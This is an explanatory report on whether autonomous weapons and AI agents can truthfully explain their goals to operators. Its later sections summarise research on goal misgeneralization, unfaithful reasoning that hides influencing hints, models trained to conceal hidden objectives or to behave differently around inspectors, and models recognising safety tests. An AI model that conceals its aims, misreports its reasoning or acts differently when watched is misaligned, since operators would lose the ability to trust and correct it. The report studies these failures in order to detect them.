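Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. Participants recruited online read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

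People who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than did people who read full ones. Median trust scores on a five-point scale were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The evidence is fairly strong for the robot (p ≈ 0.009) but weak for the drone (p ≈ 0.042), where the difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running two tests.

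The other results are mixed. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. Contrastive explanations increased people's confidence that the machine had acted correctly in two of the six situations, and their sense of understanding it in only one. If the six tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result by chance would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), so the finding about understanding may well be a false positive.

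In two situations, people who got no explanation were more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got the full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. An explanation should lower confidence if it exposes a doubtful decision, but the machines in the study were trustworthy, so the participants were losing confidence in decisions that deserved it. The study can't show whether either kind of explanation would help an operator notice a bad decision.

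One of the pancake situations also shows how a contrastive answer can go wrong. The explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which is probably what many participants wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative. For a weapon, this would mean a question box or a menu where the operator can choose "instead of waiting" or "instead of the other truck".

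### A chat interface for underwater vehicles

Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte built a chat interface called MIRIAM for operators of autonomous underwater vehicles. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, partly funded the work. The vehicles survey the seabed and can, for example, return to inspect a suspected mine.

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample conversation in which an operator asks why an autonomous vehicle is spiralling up. The interface gives two possible reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle may be getting a position from GPS or moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, the interface gives only the GPS explanation, now with high confidence. In another conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is *not* getting a GPS position, and the interface answers that the vehicle isn't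 allowed to on that part of the journey.

These explanations come from a decision tree, not from the vehicle's own software. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers built the tree from that commentary. When an operator asks a question, the interface compares the tree with the data received from the vehicle and lists the reasons that fit.

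This method works with any vehicle, including one with no written goals. But the tree is one expert's theory of how the vehicle behaves. If the expert misunderstood why the vehicle spirals up, the interface could give the wrong reason with "high confidence", because its confidence level depends on the mission data and not on whether the tree matches the vehicle's code. Where the software is available, Debrief's method of rerunning the decision is much safer.

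A later study, *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), tested how much detail the answers should include. Twenty-one people who worked with software for underwater vehicles watched videos of three missions. Each saw one style of explanation and rated how well it helped them understand the vehicle.

| Style of explanation | Average rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| All possible reasons, briefly | 5.86 |
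| All possible reasons, in detail | 5.31 |
| Only the most likely reason, in detail | 5.00 |

The brief list scored significantly higher than both other styles. In one mission, the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions, so people who saw only one reason got a different answer the second time without warning. People who saw all the reasons had less cause for surprise. Likewise, if a drone turns towards a truck, its operator should see both possible reasons, an attack or a closer look, even if one is more likely.

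The results may not apply to every crew. Each style had only seven participants, who rated their own understanding but were not tested on it. They were experts who had rated their prior knowledge above 6 out of 7, so beginners might need more detail.

The interface can answer simpler questions about a mission's status directly from the vehicle's data. According to Offshore Technology, engineers tried an early version with real vehicles in Loch Linnhe, on Scotland's west coast. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate simulation with 16 SeeByte employees. Participants who relied more on the chat knew more about the mission, but the study had no comparison group that worked without it. One participant complained that the interface could report a general electric fault but could not explain what that meant.

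### Asking a planner for the alternative

A BDI agent can compare only the options in its library. A planner searches for its own sequence of actions, so it can also work out alternatives that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how to answer a user who expected a different plan:

1. The user names something the plan lacks, such as a southern route.
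2. The software adds this to the planning problem as a constraint.
3. The planner plans again.
4. The user compares the new plan with the original one.
5. If the user has further doubts, they add another constraint to either version and repeat the process.

Suppose a drone can reach its target by a northern or a southern route, and the planner chooses the route with the lower cost, where

cost = minutes + 40 × detection risk.

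| Route | Minutes | Detection risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 0.10 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| South | 9 | 0.25 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

The planner chooses north. The operator sees that this takes longer and asks, "Why not south?" The software adds the constraint "go south", plans again, and gets a plan with a penalty score of 19. It can then report that going south scores 3 points higher, because saving three minutes subtracts 3 points but the higher detection risk adds 6.

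A good answer would also say how easily the decision could change. If *w* is the weight on risk, the two routes cost the same when

12 + 0.10*w* = 9 + 0.25*w*,

which gives *w* = 20. South would therefore win if the weight fell below 20. This is useful to know because the weight of 40 is a human choice. It means that the planner will spend up to 24 seconds to reduce the risk of detection by one percentage point. At a weight of 20, it would spend only 12. A commander who needs the radar destroyed before helicopters arrive may reasonably care more about speed than the person who set the weight did.

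The operator may also have information about the risk that the planner lacks. With the weight at 40, the planner would choose south if the detection risk there were below 0.175, since 9 + 40 × 0.175 = 16. If an enemy observation post in the south moved away yesterday, the estimate of 0.25 could easily be more than 0.075 too high.

The comparison can also show what the planner leaves out. Suppose the northern route passes close to a hospital without entering its exclusion zone. The formula contains only time and detection risk, so it gives no weight to staying further from the hospital. To notice this, an operator needs to see every term in the formula, not just that the southern route's total is 3 higher.

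Someone still has to translate the operator's question into the right constraint. "South" might mean that the whole route should stay south of a hill, or only that the final approach should come from the south. If the software adds the wrong constraint, it will compare the original plan with one the operator didn't have in mind. Showing the new route on a map would make the misunderstanding obvious.

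Sometimes the planner finds no plan that satisfies the new constraint. The operator then knows that the alternative is impossible within the drone's limits, but not which limit rules it out. They can find out by relaxing the limits one at a time. For example, if the planner finds a southern plan when the one-hour window is extended to 70 minutes, the one-hour limit was ruling it out.

Occasionally the new plan is better than the original. This can't happen with a planner that always finds the best plan, because any plan that satisfies the extra constraint was also available before. But a planner with little time may return the first reasonably good plan it finds, and an operator's question can then lead it to a better one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* treats this as useful because it confirms that the user was right to be suspicious.

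Planning could also supply the reasons that were missing from Full Spectrum Command. Van Lent and colleagues suggest writing down the basic principles of a domain and having a planner derive the tactics from them. In the building example, one principle might be that enemy fighters can leave through any unguarded door. If a player asked why the platoon has to secure the perimeter first, the software could plan an assault without that step and show the fighters escaping. Behaviour and explanation would then both come from the written principles, so an update couldn't change one without the other, though somebody would still have to choose the right principles.

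### What written goals leave out

All these methods can faithfully report a false belief, as a targeting system could have done at Minab. Debrief's questions about beliefs let the user trace a claim back to the sensor or message it came from, but no further. If the surveillance plane misidentified the aircraft, nothing in the simulated pilot's records would reveal the mistake. Each belief should therefore be stored with at least its source and time.

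A tree also contains only the goals and options that someone wrote. Suppose an operator asks, "Why did you attack instead of waiting for the bus to pass?" If the tree has no branch for waiting, Winikoff's algorithm has nothing to compare the attack with. The most useful answer would be that the drone could not have waited, because nobody had given it that option. Engineers could easily program this reply, and an operator who learned this before launch would know to keep the drone away from busy roads.

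Goal names can also mislead. A programmer might give the name "avoid civilian harm" to a branch that only lowers the drone's altitude before an attack. The software would accurately report that it was pursuing "avoid civilian harm", but the operator would probably assume it was doing much more than changing altitude. The name is only a label the programmer typed, so someone has to check that the steps under it do what it describes. Side effects, such as the hospital damage in Maoz's case, may have no name at all.

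A correct and complete tree may still be too big to report in full. If every goal has four parts and the tree has five levels below the main goal, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 actions and 340 subgoals. The answer to a question about one action is short, because only five goals lie above it. But an operator who asks what the drone intends to do can't read 340 subgoals before launch.

The software therefore has to choose what to include in its answer, and the right choice depends on who is asking. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) gives the example of a car navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. An engineer could find the reason in the log of traffic messages, but most drivers need only a symbol showing an accident on the stretch they avoided.

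Full Spectrum Command selects what to show by type of event. A mission can produce tens of thousands of log entries, but the replay's timeline marks only nine kinds, such as casualties, first contact with the enemy, and the start or end of a platoon's task. Designers also often select by level, and the game's designers kept the answers about platoons and dropped those about squads. In a weapon, selecting by level could hide what the operator needs to know, because a subgoal five levels down may be the one that sends the drone over a school. It would be safer to select by consequence and report any subgoal, at any level, that uses force or brings the drone near a protected site. The software can do this only if the programmers recorded how each step affects the surroundings as well as which goal it serves.

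## Learned behaviour and whether the answers are true

A learned policy has no written goal for a program to look up. To work out the goal of a weapon with such a policy, people can study its behaviour, split its scores into readable parts, or have a language model put an answer into words. Any of these methods can produce an answer that sounds right but is false.

### Assigned, inferred and reported goals

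The "goal" of a learned system can mean three things. The assigned goal is what the engineers rewarded in training. The inferred goal is the aim that best explains the system's behaviour. The reported goal is the one the system gives when asked.

A planner's answers about its goal usually match its behaviour, because one stored goal produces both. In a learned system they can differ. Suppose engineers rewarded a drone for destroying radars, and every radar in their simulations stood on a truck. The drone may have learned to attack trucks. A language model on the ground station that answers from the drone's documentation will tell the operator that the drone attacks radars, even if the drone would also attack a truck carrying grain.

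The operator needs the inferred goal, because it predicts the attack. But an inferred goal is only a hypothesis, and a lot of evidence does nothing to test it. After each flight,

new odds of "trucks" = old odds × P(flight | trucks) / P(flight | radars).

If every radar is on a truck, both hypotheses predict the same flights. The fraction is then 1, and even ten thousand successful flights don't change the odds. Suppose testers instead put a radar on a tripod beside an empty truck, and that a truck-seeking drone would attack the truck 90% of the time and a radar-seeking one 10% of the time. One attack on the truck would then multiply the odds that the drone seeks trucks by 9, and two would multiply them by 81.

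### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this failure in a video game called CoinRun. The software learned to play through reinforcement learning, using trial and error to find which actions earn the most reward. The game's character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

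Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The character still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. The researchers acknowledge that other aims, such as heading for a tall wall, could explain the same behaviour, but their further experiments favoured "move right".

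A simple success rate could have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure might suggest that the agent was seeking the coin and often failing. A character that runs right will often bump into a coin by accident, just as a drone that seeks trucks will destroy many radars if most radars are on trucks.

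More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

But engineers have to guess what to vary. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and an operator would probably not have thought to ask which one the agent was following.

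Training can also lead an agent to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though this earned it no extra reward. Similarly, a drone that had to destroy a guard vehicle before it could destroy most radars in training might go on attacking guard vehicles where there is no radar.

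### Splitting a learned value into named parts

Engineers can make some of a learned system's reasons readable if they plan for it before training. Software trained by reinforcement learning often estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it will receive if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues as usual. If the software picks the action with the highest estimate, it can show that number to an operator. But as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out, a single number combines everything that counted for and against the action.

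Reward decomposition keeps these factors apart. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer splits the reward into named types before learning starts, and the value then splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

The software learns each part separately and adds the parts up to choose an action, so an operator who sees the parts sees the numbers the software used to choose. Researchers originally proposed learning the parts separately to make training more efficient, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce performance.

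Suppose a learned system faces a version of Maoz's case, with a munitions depot next to a hospital and a production hall that has nothing beside it. With invented values, the parts might be:

| Part of the value | Depot | Production hall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the target | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Hindered fire response | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| Own losses | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
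| Total | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

From the totals, an operator learns only that the depot is the better target. The parts show that it is the worse target for direct damage, and that it wins because something will keep the fire crews away. Without that part, the depot would score 0.45 and the hall 0.65. The choice would also change if the software counted hindered fire response at less than half its present weight, since

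0.45 + 0.45*w* = 0.65 + 0.05*w*

gives *w* = 0.5.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of part-by-part comparison a "reward difference explanation". It also describes a shorter version, the "minimal sufficient explanation", which would suit an operator with little time. Here that could be the second row alone, because a gain of 0.40 outweighs the loss of 0.20.

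The operator can see the reason in the table only because the designers named "hindered fire response" before training. If they had named only damage and own losses, the same system might have shown 0.95 and −0.05 for the depot, and 0.75 and −0.05 for the hall. The operator would have learned, correctly, that the depot would suffer more damage, but nothing about the hospital. Designers who had thought about fire crews would probably have noticed the danger and changed the scoring. Reward decomposition is therefore likely to be least useful when the system acts for a reason that nobody foresaw. Even the fuller table doesn't mention a hospital, so the operator still has to ask what will delay the fire crews.

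The values must also come from the component that chooses the action. In many systems, one network (the "actor") chooses actions and another (the "critic") estimates values to guide training. Langosco and colleagues found that in the game CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. An explanation based on the critic's values would have described an aim that didn't determine the character's moves.

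Researchers have mostly tried reward decomposition on toy problems and old video games. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) extends it to a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying agent that has to land, and converts the parts of the reward into pictures and template sentences. But landing is much simpler than choosing a target, and designers can list in advance nearly everything that matters for it.

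### Testing what language models say about their reasons

A language-model agent needs no named parts to reply to a question. It will explain any decision fluently, so researchers have had to find ways to test whether its explanations are faithful. One common test plants a reason and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
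2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a test of this kind, with six types of hint, to two reasoning models, which are language models that write out their steps before answering. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily true. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

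In a weapon, the hint could come from an officer who tells a language-model agent that intelligence staff think the white truck carries the radar. The agent might then label the truck a radar and explain that its shape and heat match the target profile. The label would have come from the staff's opinion, but to the operator it would look like independent confirmation.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. Hints written into the question changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. It didn't in the other 3,115, which are about one in ten of all the questions asked with such a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little relation to size, so a model small enough for a drone isn't necessarily less faithful than a large one.

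These percentages depend heavily on how researchers judge the reasoning. Young used two methods. One had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
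| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for expert opinion is more than 43 percentage points. A model's output can mention the professor but present the same answer as the model's own independent conclusion, which passes a word search but misleads the reader. An army that demands "90% faithful answers" from a supplier would therefore have to specify the test as well as the figure.

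Operators are also more likely to read the final answer than the reasoning. In a rougher, keyword-only count, Young found that the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. If engineers build a weapon around such a model, they should at least have software compare the reasoning with the answer and warn the operator when the answer leaves something out.

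Tests with planted hints cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it with different arguments. An operator could ask whether the northern truck is more likely than the southern one to be the radar, then ask the reverse. If the answer is yes both times, at least one of the explanations must be wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can misstate its reasons the same way every time.

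Answers to what-if questions are easier to check, because engineers can run the agent on hundreds of simulated scenes and count how often its predictions about itself come true.

### How well models report what they have learned

The hint tests measure what models leave out. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately models can report preferences they acquired in training, and compared all three kinds of goal.

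Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained two language models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used statistics to infer the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

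| Weights compared | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned and inferred | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred and reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred and reported, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Versions of the models without the training gave reports that had almost no correlation with the inferred weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would prefer. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), and practice raises this to a little over half. If an agent in a weapon reported that it cares more about bystanders than about speed, an operator would have some reason to believe it, but not enough to rely on the report when deciding whether to use the weapon on a particular street.

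*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions what such results show. Training may have taught the model a fact about its own preferences, so it could report them accurately by recalling that fact rather than by observing how it makes the decision. In the second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues used the assigned weights as the correct answers. A model that had memorised all its assigned weights would have scored 0.84 or 0.87, better than any of the actual reports.

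The source of a true answer can matter to an operator, because a remembered fact can go out of date. If engineers retrain only the part of a drone that selects targets, the drone may go on describing its old preferences. True and invented details can also appear in the same answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can sometimes answer accurately about their internal states, but often add details that nobody can verify and that may be made up.

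### Models with a hidden objective

None of these models had been trained to mislead anyone about its aims. A weapon's model might have been, for example if someone tampered with it in the supply chain. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams identified the objective.

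That result is encouraging, but it came from only one model and four teams. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered users, while others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. After further training, the models rarely admitted these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

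The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. For the models that were hardest to investigate, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools. A more capable investigator might do better, since this one ran on a fairly small model, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely in training.

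In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this. The behaviour is particularly relevant to weapons because a drone that behaved differently around inspectors could pass every interview and still act in ways its crew did not expect.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much true explanations help and how much false ones hurt. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI investigator saw ten of each model's decisions, with or without its explanations, and had to predict its other decisions.

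| The model's training in explanation | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| No training in explanation | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| False explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% |

True explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points and false ones lowered it by 1.9, so reading the explanations would improve accuracy on average if more than about 18% of them were true (1.9 / (8.8 + 1.9) ≈ 0.18). That threshold is far too low for weapons. The investigator could compare each explanation with ten real decisions, but an operator may have no past decisions to compare. The figures also give every mistake equal weight, whereas one false answer about a hospital can do more harm than many true answers about empty fields can prevent.

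Even in this simple task, no method predicted more than about 61% of the model's decisions when the rule depended on four facts and the model had no training in explanation. That is not much better than chance, and a weapon's choice of target would surely depend on more than four facts.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can't trust a model's answers can try to read its internal activity. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would affect the numbers at the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

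J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The method multiplies the model's current internal state, *h*, by *J* and passes the result through the model's normal output step. This ranks the words that the state would tend to make the model use, now or later, even if the model never writes them.

The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score highly on a flawed scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. It sometimes also showed "fake" or "fictional" when a model was taking a safety test. When the researchers suppressed the activity corresponding to those words, some models behaved worse. A model may therefore behave well on a test range partly because it recognises the test.

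A ranked list of words does not fully answer an operator's question. In the munitions case, the lens might show "hospital" whether the system was avoiding the hospital or counting on the damage to it. The lens reads mainly single words and misses most of a model's internal activity. It also requires the model to have a vocabulary, so it would not work in this form on a learned policy that outputs only steering commands.

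Other methods have similar gaps. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) recovered planted objectives, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in all six of its test runs. But the method compared conversations where the objective appeared with others where it did not, so someone already had to know where it appeared. Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activity, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that these models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An operator using one would need to know whether to trust it as well as the weapon.

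Zhong and colleagues found that most tools of this kind did not help their investigator. The exceptions measure how strongly each input affects the decision. The best of these raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% when the models had not been trained to give explanations, and to 78.7% when the models gave false explanations. Many of the other tools mostly detected which facts the model had been given, not which ones mattered to its decision. An engineer who finds that a drone's network registers a hospital still has to find out whether the hospital changes what the drone does.

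Engineers may be able to recognise faithful answers by how the network produces them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) traced which parts of a model contributed to its decisions and which to its reports about them. The two overlapped more in models that reported accurately. If this were also true of weapons, engineers could flag doubtful answers without knowing the right ones, but so far the evidence comes from a restricted laboratory setting.

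Better models won't necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

None of these experiments tested a weapon. Their models answered exam questions, chose flats or played a fictitious assistant, usually with no time pressure and no enemy. The experiments show that a fluent answer can be false and that people can measure how often this happens, but an army can't assume the same percentages apply to its own drones. It would have to repeat the tests on the exact software it intends to use.

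### When a weapon keeps learning

Those tests would also have to be recent, because a true answer can become false if the weapon keeps learning. Suppose a reusable drone attacks when the learned value of a target exceeds a learned penalty for people nearby. On Monday the value of a radar truck is 0.60 and the penalty for a bus beside it is 0.80. The operator asks what the drone would do if a bus were there, and the drone correctly answers that it would not attack.

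Now suppose the drone lowers the penalty by 5% after each attack near people in which it records no harm to them. After six such attacks the penalty is

0.80 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.59,

and the drone would attack the truck beside the bus. Monday's answer has become false, although no single update changed much. The drone's records are also likely to be biased, because a camera in the air can see a truck explode but not the people whom rescuers find under a wall the next day. It could learn that attacks near people are harmless simply because nobody told it otherwise.

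The commentary on Homeland Security News Wire warns that adversaries can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive weapon observes, creating weaknesses in how it adapts. It adds that certification establishes only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. An answer to an operator's question is likewise limited to the conditions and time in which it was given. The commentary does not claim that any weapon already adapts this way on the battlefield, and it says the recent drone attacks in Ukraine were not examples.

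Continual learning also makes questioning a copy less useful. If a crew questions a copy of the software on a laptop while the drone learns from its missions, the copy and the drone's software will gradually diverge. If ten drones learn separately, the crew has ten different systems to question.

A weapon that has stopped learning can surprise its operator too. The CoinRun agent learned nothing new after training, and it failed because researchers moved the coin. But if the software is fixed, engineers can at least test the drone in the new situation, and the result stays valid for that software.

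The commentary recommends clear limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and ways to deactivate or reassess them when their behaviour changes. For questioning, the simplest protection is to switch off learning before the crew asks its questions and keep it off until the mission ends. If the drone learns in flight, the crew can't know whether the answers it got before launch still hold when the drone reaches its target. Engineers could install updates between missions, repeat the important questions after each update, and label every answer with the software version it applies to. The drone would adapt more slowly, which is a real disadvantage if the enemy changes its camouflage every week.

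## What operators do with the answers

Even if a crew has switched off its drone's learning and engineers have confirmed that the drone's answers are true, the operator may still overlook an answer, misread it, or trust the drone more simply because it gave one. Psychologists have studied how people use such information, mostly by having students choose between plans for unmanned vehicles on a computer screen, in conditions much calmer than combat. True information usually helps the students decide, but it can also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

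### Three levels of information

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should tell the person supervising it. They based it partly on the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three matching levels of information. For the radar-hunting drone, they might look like this:

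| Level | What the machine reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goal, plan and current action | Searching for the radar, then approaching from the south |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The southern approach stays out of the radar's view and clear of the hospital |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are | 80% chance of destroying the radar; traffic on the road unknown |

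An operator with information from all three levels would still lack some answers. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome of the drone's chosen plan, so it leaves out what the drone would do if a bus drove into the area. Level 2 covers the constraints behind the current plan, which may be only a few of the drone's constraints.

Chen and colleagues suggest that operators don't always need every level, and that the proposed action and predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, reported that nobody had yet tested this. Using this shortcut with a weapon could be dangerous. If an air-defence crew learns only that the system will fire at an incoming missile and has a 90% chance of hitting it, they have no way to judge whether the object is a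 missile.

### Choosing between two plans

The best-known test of the model is an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Every participant did three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information in each block. Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because the program had not accounted for something, such as a new intelligence report or the commander's intent.

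Bhaskara gives the participants' scores for the two fuller displays and how much these improved on the scores for the simplest one. The remaining figures follow from these. The last column combines the scores for the five missions in which Plan A was right and the three in which it was wrong.

| What the program showed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All correct decisions |
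|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting Plan A in every mission. Seeing the reasons helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Statements of uncertainty, such as a warning that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown, mainly helped them reject bad plans. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and didn't report a higher workload.

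These are good results, but participants still accepted about one bad plan in five when they had all the information, even though the reasons and uncertainties on the screen were always accurate.

The program was also wrong far more often than any army would tolerate. A person who sees three mistakes in eight missions has good reason to stay alert, but an operator whose weapon has been right 400 times in a row may not. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study, calls this the "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice when they need to take over. The 81% in the table therefore probably overstates how often operators would catch a reliable weapon's rare mistakes.

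Follow-up experiments gave more mixed results. One replication separated predicted outcomes from uncertainty, and participants again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. In another experiment, participants supervised a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Predicted outcomes helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its actions, but adding uncertainty information did not help further.

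In a more worrying experiment, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town under a heavy workload while a route-planning program called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and accepted fewer bad recommendations. A third group also saw the age of the report behind the reason, such as "1 hour", and lost most of that benefit. The participants who did best also trusted RoboLeader least.

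This matters because an officer needed to know the age of the data about the school in Minab. The experiment suggests that a bare number may not help, because "1 hour" could mean that the fog is confirmed or that it has had an hour to clear. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that less ambiguous information might have had a different effect. A targeting system could, for example, warn that its last image of a building is seven years old and that the building's use may have changed, though someone would need to test whether officers act on it.

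### When people can ask for more

In these experiments, the program displayed its information whether or not participants wanted it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when operators ask questions, because it let people decide when to see more. In the first of its two studies, 73 students did 150 missions each, choosing the better of two unmanned vehicles. A program recommended one and was right 80% of the time. For 50 of the missions, participants could choose between a simple display and a detailed one that showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's score.

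Across the two studies, participants chose the detailed display for 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake carried a larger penalty. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when it was fixed.

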